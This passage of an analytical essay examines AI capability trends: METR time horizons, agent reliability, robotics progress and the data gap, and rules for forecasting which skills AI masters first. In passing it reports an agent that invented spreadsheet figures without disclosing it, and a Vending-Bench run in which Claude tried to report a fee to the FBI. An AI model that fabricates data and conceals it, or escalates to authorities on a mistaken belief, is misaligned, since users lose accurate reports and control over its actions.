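The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

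A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Almost all of the rapid rise between GPT-4 and o1 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range.

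### What the 80 per cent horizon shows

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of failure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, halving each time the task gets longer by *h*:

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Setting this equal to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80 per cent horizon of log(0.8)/log(0.5) × *h*, or about 0.32*h*. If Ord's model is right, every agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon.

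This worked well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Its 50 and 80 per cent horizons were about 55 and 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a ratio of 0.36. It failed for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. That predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes.

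Those two horizons are enough to reconstruct METR's whole curve for Claude Opus 4.5. On that curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

| Human time for the task | Half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 96% | 84% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 84% | 69% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is much flatter than the half-life model predicts. Claude failed more of the short tasks than predicted, and the curve implies that it would complete far more of the very long ones. This is most likely because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI model.

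In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, six attempts at a task would all have succeeded or all failed only 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent, of the time.

A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some two-hour tasks reliably and can't do others however often it tries, rather than being competent at all of them but making a random mistake every few hours. Part of the curve's flatness may come from the measurements, since errors in the human times would also flatten it, and METR published the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 before its March correction.

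### Why long work was harder to learn

The finished reports, contracts, programs and mathematical papers on the internet rarely show the phone calls, abandoned drafts and changes of plan behind them. Pretraining could therefore teach a model what good work looks like much better than how to carry it out over several days. Facts were easier to learn from this text because people write them down to pass them on.

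Reinforcement learning lets a model practise, but rewards become rare as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, only 0.6 per cent of attempts succeed. With DeepSeek's method, all sixteen attempts in a group would fail about 91 per cent of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. Even a success gives little guidance, since one reward at the end does not show which of the 100 steps mattered.

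Memory is another proposed cause. A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it takes in at once, but its network normally stops changing when training ends. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. A human employee becomes more useful over months by learning what colleagues want. An agent can keep notes, but they are a poor substitute for practice.

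*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, supports this explanation. It compares language models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, scoring each ability out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
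| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 close to full marks for knowledge, but still gave GPT-5 zero for storing new memories. These separate scores are more informative than the totals, because there is no particular reason to give speed the same weight as reasoning. They treated long context windows and search tools as ways of hiding the lack of memory, but someone who only wants the work done may not care how a system remembers.

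Memory does not explain every failure either. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, agents ran a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had some disastrous runs. In one, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns did not tend to start when the context window filled up, so the researchers doubted that a lack of memory caused them.

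Poor recovery from errors fits that story better. A model trained to continue text may treat its own earlier mistakes as evidence of the kind of text it is continuing, and so make more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed, leaving only the steps to carry out. Earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered immediately, but Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering. Asking a model to reconsider can also make it abandon a correct answer, so self-correction helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

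The success of reasoning models suggests that poor recovery from errors was a large part of why earlier models struggled with long tasks. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rise in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. None of these improvements required a model that keeps learning after training.

### Could the models plan?

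Some researchers blamed an inability to plan. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his students tested language models on block-stacking problems like those that STRIPS had solved in the 1970s. The best ordinary language model they reported in 2024 solved 62.6 per cent. The models had evidently relied on familiar wording, because no ordinary model solved more than about 5 per cent when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones and left the logic unchanged.

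OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, then solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 per cent of problems that needed at least twenty steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on standard planning problems, though disguising the wording still lowered GPT-5's score.

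Planning in closed domains improved greatly within about a year, while agents still struggled with ordinary projects. A plan for stacking blocks stays correct unless someone moves a block, but a plan for producing a company's annual report has to change when a figure turns out to be missing or the client dislikes the first draft.

### Messier work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support conclusions about jobs. He draws on METR's own published list of ways the tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. In an office, people may also disagree about what the task is or whether it was done well.

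The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 paid freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and they accepted the best agent's work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, had a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours, so the low score cannot be due to length alone. Many of the projects also required judging pictures, sound or three-dimensional designs.

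Agents have improved quickly on tasks that need only a computer screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These are the company's own figures. On a newer version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a simulated year, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

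AI models have improved less at work that depends on judgement. METR (2026) included a set of conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For its November update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5's designs were graded "borderline above the bar", while those of every model from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR had too few tasks of this kind for anyone to fit a trend yet.

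### Are better agents more reliable?

An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks may be very useful to someone who checks the results, but unacceptable if it issues refunds unsupervised. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA requires web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service.

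They ran each task five times to see how often the result changed. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

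Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, despite large gains in accuracy. The agents handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

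Some of the apparent lack of progress could come from how consistency is scored. A model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score, while a more useful successor that succeeds three times in five gets only 0.04. The score can therefore fall when agents start to solve harder tasks. The scoring would not explain why agents are sensitive to wording or remain poor at recognising their own mistakes.

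Some developers now report how often their models succeed on every one of several attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5 per cent of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, that would require 91 per cent accuracy on each attempt. More probably, the model answers many of them correctly every time and regularly gets others wrong, as GPT-5 did with METR's tasks.

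### Is the gap closing or moving to longer tasks?

METR finds very similar trends in the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons, so reliable performance on its tasks seems to follow the same path as performance at even odds, but later. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50 per cent horizon, a delay of about fourteen months if horizons double every four months. If this pattern held in general, agents would eventually become reliable at tasks of any given length, but there would always be longer tasks that they could do only some of the time.

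Records of real work are less encouraging. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

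In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as high. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would explain much of the difference. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

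OpenAI's figures suggest how agents can improve quickly without becoming dependable. Fitting a curve like METR's to its two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation is rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80 per cent values lie far outside their range. But it agrees with Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecast. In those seven months, agents became able to do many long tasks but apparently kept failing some short ones.

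Even an 80 per cent success rate is too low for most unattended work. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

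## How far behind are robots, and why?

Robotics covers several capabilities, which progressed at different rates. By late 2026, driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities, and a humanoid robot had run a half-marathon faster than the human record, but no robot could reliably clean up an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots were furthest behind at manipulation, the handling of objects.

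Videos often make robots look more capable than they are. A company can publish its best attempt, played at up to ten times its real speed, and a person may be steering the robot by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. Repeated tests are better evidence because they give a success rate, and paid use shows that a customer finds the robot worth its cost. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, weighed such evidence for 14 tasks:

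| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish, watering plants, connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys |
| Works in the laboratory | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages |
| Pilot use | Delivering food, carrying a person through a large building |
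| Commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

### Robots in homes

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry by 2021, but in early 2026 no robot was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. Robots from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, folded t-shirts and shorts successfully 95 per cent of the time and harder items such as jeans 75 per cent of the time, according to Rivière and Denain. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99 per cent judged acceptable, but towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

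Figure, a Californian company, published a harder test in September 2026. It sent humanoid robots into 30 homes that its model, Helix 2.5, had not seen in training, to do three chores they had practised elsewhere: tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. Figure said they could recover from mistakes without direct human help, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and that nobody had independently reviewed them.

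Another company, 1X, was taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. It comes with only basic autonomy, so owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores. A tidy room may therefore be weak evidence of what NEO can do alone.

Kitchens are harder still. In February 2026 Figure's robot could load and unload a dishwasher, except for small cutlery, but no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. In the best cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

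Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an independent test from November in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around a warehouse. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. Specialised robot models might grasp objects better, but these general-purpose models were far better at moving the robot around than at handling objects.

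### Robots at work

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, but most repeat programmed movements. Warehouse picking is the main exception. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of object at close to human speed, and alerts a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems were more than 99 per cent reliable.

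Humanoids are less established. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese bearing factory handled 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 per cent. The robots took 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At their speed, a 98 per cent success rate would mean about one failure per robot every half hour, so someone has to stay nearby.

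Most larger orders are still only planned. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year warehouse project that depends on successful trials. Robots doing paid work also commonly rely on remote human helpers. A customer account published by Physical Intelligence says the company's newer models pack orders faster and tire the "remote intervention team" less.

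Independent tests of freely available models gave much worse results. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the best of four such models reached 5 per cent of human output at picking and placing objects, and needed human help about every four minutes.

### Why walking and driving came earlier

Walking robots can practise in simulation. Figure trained the balance controller in *Introducing Helix 02* entirely this way, in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The developers randomly varied the conditions so that the controller would learn to cope with real ones. This doesn't work perfectly. Fauna Robotics' robot managed almost every floor until it tripped on one unusually rough carpet, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. But walking tolerates larger errors than grasping does. A walking robot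 can usually correct a slightly misplaced foot, and it can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without failing, while a hand that misses a glass by that much can't pick it up.

Driverless cars have a similar advantage because they do not need to grasp anything. Their main difficulty was safety. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance was:

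−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers were assessing their own employer, but the difference is large. Remote staff also guide Waymo's cars in unfamiliar situations.

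### How a robot learns from a language model

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, introduced the design that most robot models now use. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coke near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she wasn't in its training data, because the underlying model had learned from the internet what she looked like.

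Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how Physical Intelligence built a recent one:

- The developers started with a version of Google's Gemma 3, a model with four billion adjustable connections that had already learned from images and text.
- They collected recordings of robots doing tasks, often under human control. Each recording contained camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands it received.
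- They trained the model to predict the next short sequence of commands from recent images, joint positions and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". A smaller network attached to the main one produces the commands.
- In use, the robot carries out some of the predicted movements, looks again and makes a new prediction.

In form, this resembles pretraining on text. The training raises the average of

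log π(next actions | recent observations, prompt)

where π is the probability the model gives to the recorded actions.

One problem is that people do the same task in different ways, and a model that averages two good ways of folding a shirt may produce a bad one. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. These labels let the model learn even from failures, and users could ask it for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The model folded t-shirts with 80 per cent success on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

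This is an advance in transfer, the ability to use a skill with a new robot, object or place. But when the company opened its latest models to other robot makers in October, it still expected them to upload their own data and train the models further for each use (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

Competing systems include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and the Chinese model Spirit v1.6. Spirit led the RoboArena ranking in June 2026, ahead of a model from Nvidia (Jungco, 2026, *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*). Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on puzzles such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, and the best specialised models did better on those.

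### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording robots' movements on a similar scale. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates the shortage by converting training data into time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large vision and language model learns from. As a rough check, suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens and a person reads 320 a minute:

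15 trillion ÷ 320 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

The largest reported dataset from teleoperated robots held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators took almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's training data would take 100,000 years.

The estimate is a good measure of the shortage but a poor forecast of how long it will last, since companies can add robots. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* cites a figure of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce about 8,300 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years of data in twelve years. But much of that data would show the same few factory movements, and Goldberg stresses that a general-purpose robot needs varied data. Nobody knows whether it needs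 100,000 years' worth. A child learns to handle objects in a few years, and a robot model that starts with knowledge from the internet has less to learn from robot data.

Goldberg also doubts that video or simulation can substitute for robot data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Simulated grasping looks realistic but often gets the contact wrong, because friction and small deformations are difficult to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

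### Touch, cost and breakage

Rodney Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

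Brooks argued that machines learned speech, pictures and text only after people had spent decades developing ways to record and transmit them. No comparable technology exists for touch. Figure and Tesla planned to train robots largely on videos of people, which leave out the forces involved. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

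The numbed woman did light the match, so touch may matter more for speed than for success. A slow robot can still be useful. Folding towels takes little touch or precision, which may be why robots learned it first. Figure has since added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips. In Shanghai, robotic arms that sense force install memory cards in a working factory. Their use supports Brooks's view that force matters, but also suggests that engineers can supply enough force sensing for a fixed, narrow job.

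Practice is also slow and expensive, because a robot works in real time, wears out and breaks things. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000, according to Rivière and Denain, although Unitree sells a smaller one for $13,500. Running the software can be expensive too. In a test with real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra used $164 worth of AI processing per attempt to stand three bottles upright, and succeeded five times in ten. With better control software and the same model, the cost fell to about $13 and the success rate rose to ten out of ten. That result favours Goldberg's preferred approach of combining learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work and collecting data from them.

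A home robot also has to be very reliable. A robot that handled 50 dishes a day and broke one in a thousand would break a dish about every three weeks. In a separate part of the November simulation, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

### Will more data be enough?

Many roboticists expect scale to solve these problems as it did for language. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data-driven methods in a debate that Goldberg moderated. Figure has since provided some of the best evidence for these methods. In its test of 30 homes, a model first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained the same way but without that dataset. In *Project Go-Big*, the company had already taught a humanoid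 to navigate cluttered homes using human video and no robot demonstrations.

Neither result refutes Brooks, because navigation doesn't require touch, and bedding, towels and toys don't require precise handling. Testing whether robots trained on human video can handle keys, cutlery or shirt buttons would come closer to settling the argument.

General-purpose models are also improving at physical tasks without special training. On a set of robot tasks designed by Anthropic, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Performance on tasks needing precision also began to improve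 after a year without measurable progress. Three months is a short period, and doing well on benchmarks has often been easier than working in a new building, but these figures are good evidence that robotics is advancing.

Ten months before those figures appeared, Narayanan warned in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that expecting robotics to stay hard was "false comfort", given how suddenly computer vision had improved. The comparison with vision is imperfect because vision researchers already had millions of labelled photographs, while roboticists still have to create most of their data.

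Narayanan also expects new technology to spread slowly even after a breakthrough, and notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Robots have a further constraint because companies have to manufacture each one. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, while humanoid makers worldwide shipped about 25,000 robots in six months.

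## What best explains the order?

Robots have little recorded data to learn from, practise slowly, and attempt things that animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. Any of these facts could explain why household robots came late, so robots alone can't show which explanation is right. Chess, prose and mathematics are better tests because the explanations lead to different predictions about them.

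To compare the explanations, one can turn each into a rule that a forecaster could have applied in advance:

- Evolutionary age: skills that evolved recently come before old ones.
- Data: skills with many recorded examples come first.
- Checking: skills whose results a program can check cheaply come first.
- Length: tasks that take a person little time come first.
- Closedness: tasks with a complete set of rules come before open-ended ones.
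- Body: tasks that need no physical contact with the world come first.
- Attention: whatever gets the most money and researchers comes first.

Moravec gave the evolutionary rule, and Turing used a version of the body rule in 1948. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of neural networks, offered a length rule in 2016. He thought AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) criticises Ng for vastly underestimating how complex unconscious perception and thought are. His rule also doesn't cover longer tasks, since he didn't claim that they were out of reach.

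The attention rule comes from Narayanan, who argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. He doesn't offer the rule as a forecasting method, and it would be hard to use as one because funding often comes only after a first success.

### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known account of the checking rule is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* by Jason Wei, who had earlier led Google's work on written-out reasoning. Wei starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. For other tasks, checking is harder. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

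Wei's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

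People can sometimes create these conditions by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that met all five conditions.

He supports the law by pointing out that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets the first four conditions. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, a list of solved benchmarks will include few of them, however good AI is at them. The word "solvable" also weakens the law, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem is not solvable yet.

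Frey and Osborne came close to the same rule in 2013. In a passage quoted in Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), they expected computers to do well where the criteria for success are quantifiable and easy to evaluate. Their reason was that a programmer has to specify the task. Neural networks made that reason obsolete, but the criterion became useful again when developers began to train models with rewards.

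### Eight capabilities and seven rules

Four of the capabilities below had arrived in some sense by 2022: chess, sorting photographs, fluent text and coding (as suggestions to programmers). The other four came later or are not yet reliable. "Predicted" means the rule would have put the capability in the correct half, and "silent" means the rule doesn't clearly place it in either half.

| Capability | Evolutionary age | Data | Checking | Length | Closedness | Body | Attention |
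|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (early) | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Sorting photographs (early) | Contradicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Fluent text (early) | Predicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Silent |
| Coding (early) | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Predicted |
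| Competition mathematics (late) | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Silent |
| Long sums by a language model without tools (late) | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Long office tasks (late) | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Contradicted |
| Household robotics (late) | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Predicted | Contradicted |

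Several of these marks are debatable. Household robotics contradicts the length rule because picking up a plate takes a person about a second. The body rule gets robots right but doesn't predict the order of the other seven.

The data rule does best, with seven correct and none wrong, but this score overstates its success. The rule is correct about chess, which has plenty of recorded games, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second rather than by learning from those games. The rule's prediction for office work depends on what counts as a recorded example. A forecaster in 2019 could easily have counted finished reports, which rarely record the work behind them, and concluded that office tasks would come early.

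The data rule also can't explain why mathematical ability arrived when it did. The amount of published mathematics changed little between 2022 and 2025, while language models went from failing at simple sums to winning Olympiad gold. The main change was in how developers trained the models.

### Why the training method matters

| Main method | Period when it produced the major advances | What limited it | Examples |
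|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and search | 1950s to 1990s | Whether people could state the rules | Theorem-proving, chess |
| Learning from labelled examples | From 2012 | The supply of labelled examples | Sorting photographs |
| Pretraining on text | From about 2018 | The supply of text | Fluent prose, short programs |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | From 2024 | Whether a program could check the result | Competition mathematics, longer coding tasks |

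Most of the rules describe what limited one of these methods. How closed a task was mattered most when programmers wrote a system's instructions by hand, and it became a poor guide once networks learned from examples. Data mattered most for pretraining, and the ability to check answers became important for language models when developers rewarded them for correct ones.

Fluent text came before mathematics, although mathematics is far easier to check, because pretraining makes no use of a proof checker. Reinforcement learning can use one, but it needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, so pretraining had to raise the success rate before easy checking could help. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At one success in ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent.

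Coding came earlier than mathematics because it had both advantages, a huge supply of text and automatic tests. Long office tasks have neither a comparable record of how the work is done nor a reliable way to check it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents' success rates on occupational tasks were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. One agent that couldn't read its source data made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without saying so. A reward based on whether the spreadsheet looks complete would encourage this kind of fabrication.

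Wei's argument also helps explain why AI has progressed more slowly on tasks that need a body. He attributes the faster progress of digital work to speed of iteration, so on his view physical tasks lag largely because robots practise slowly.

This combined explanation fits the record better than any single rule, but anyone can build an explanation that fits after the event. To apply it in advance, a forecaster would need to know the next training method. Erdil's essay gives an example of expectations going wrong without that knowledge. In the late 2010s economists described AI as "prediction machines", which suited the networks of the time, and many assumed that future AI would be similar and didn't expect models that write.

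### Erdil's predictions of December 2024

In December 2024, Erdil forecast that four kinds of mental work would come before dexterous trades such as plumbing. His forecast was specific enough to score, but only on the order, because he gave no dates or probabilities.

| Prediction | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Score | Would a data rule agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract research early | Olympiad gold and some new proofs, but agents failed at open-ended machine-learning research | Right for mathematics, undecided for the rest | No |
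| Software engineering early | Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Right | Yes |
| Non-physical arts early | Expert readers preferred some short passages by a specially trained model, but blind tests have not covered whole novels | Partly right | Yes |
| Parts of management early | Agents made money in a simulated business, but far less than a good strategy could have earned | Undecided | No |
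| Dexterous trades late | Robots still had serious trouble with keys, cables and cutlery | Right so far | Yes |

None of his predictions has clearly been wrong, but some were safe. When he made them, Google was already using AI to write a quarter of its new code, and image generators had been popular for two years. A forecaster who expected only that AI would do screen work before manual work, as Turing might have, would have predicted the same order.

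Erdil's predictions match the data rule on software, the arts and the trades, partly because he included data in his reasoning. He named research and management as areas where good data was scarce, so they are better tests of his evolutionary argument. Progress in mathematics fits that argument better than a simple data rule, but it fits Wei's rule equally well. Research without a clear score has also lagged, as expected under Wei's rule. Management might help distinguish Erdil's explanation from Wei's, but Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary chatbot use.

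Schaal presents the close match between his exposure index and Erdil's list as support for the theory. But he built the index from factors Erdil had proposed, so the match mainly confirms that the AI raters applied those factors as intended.

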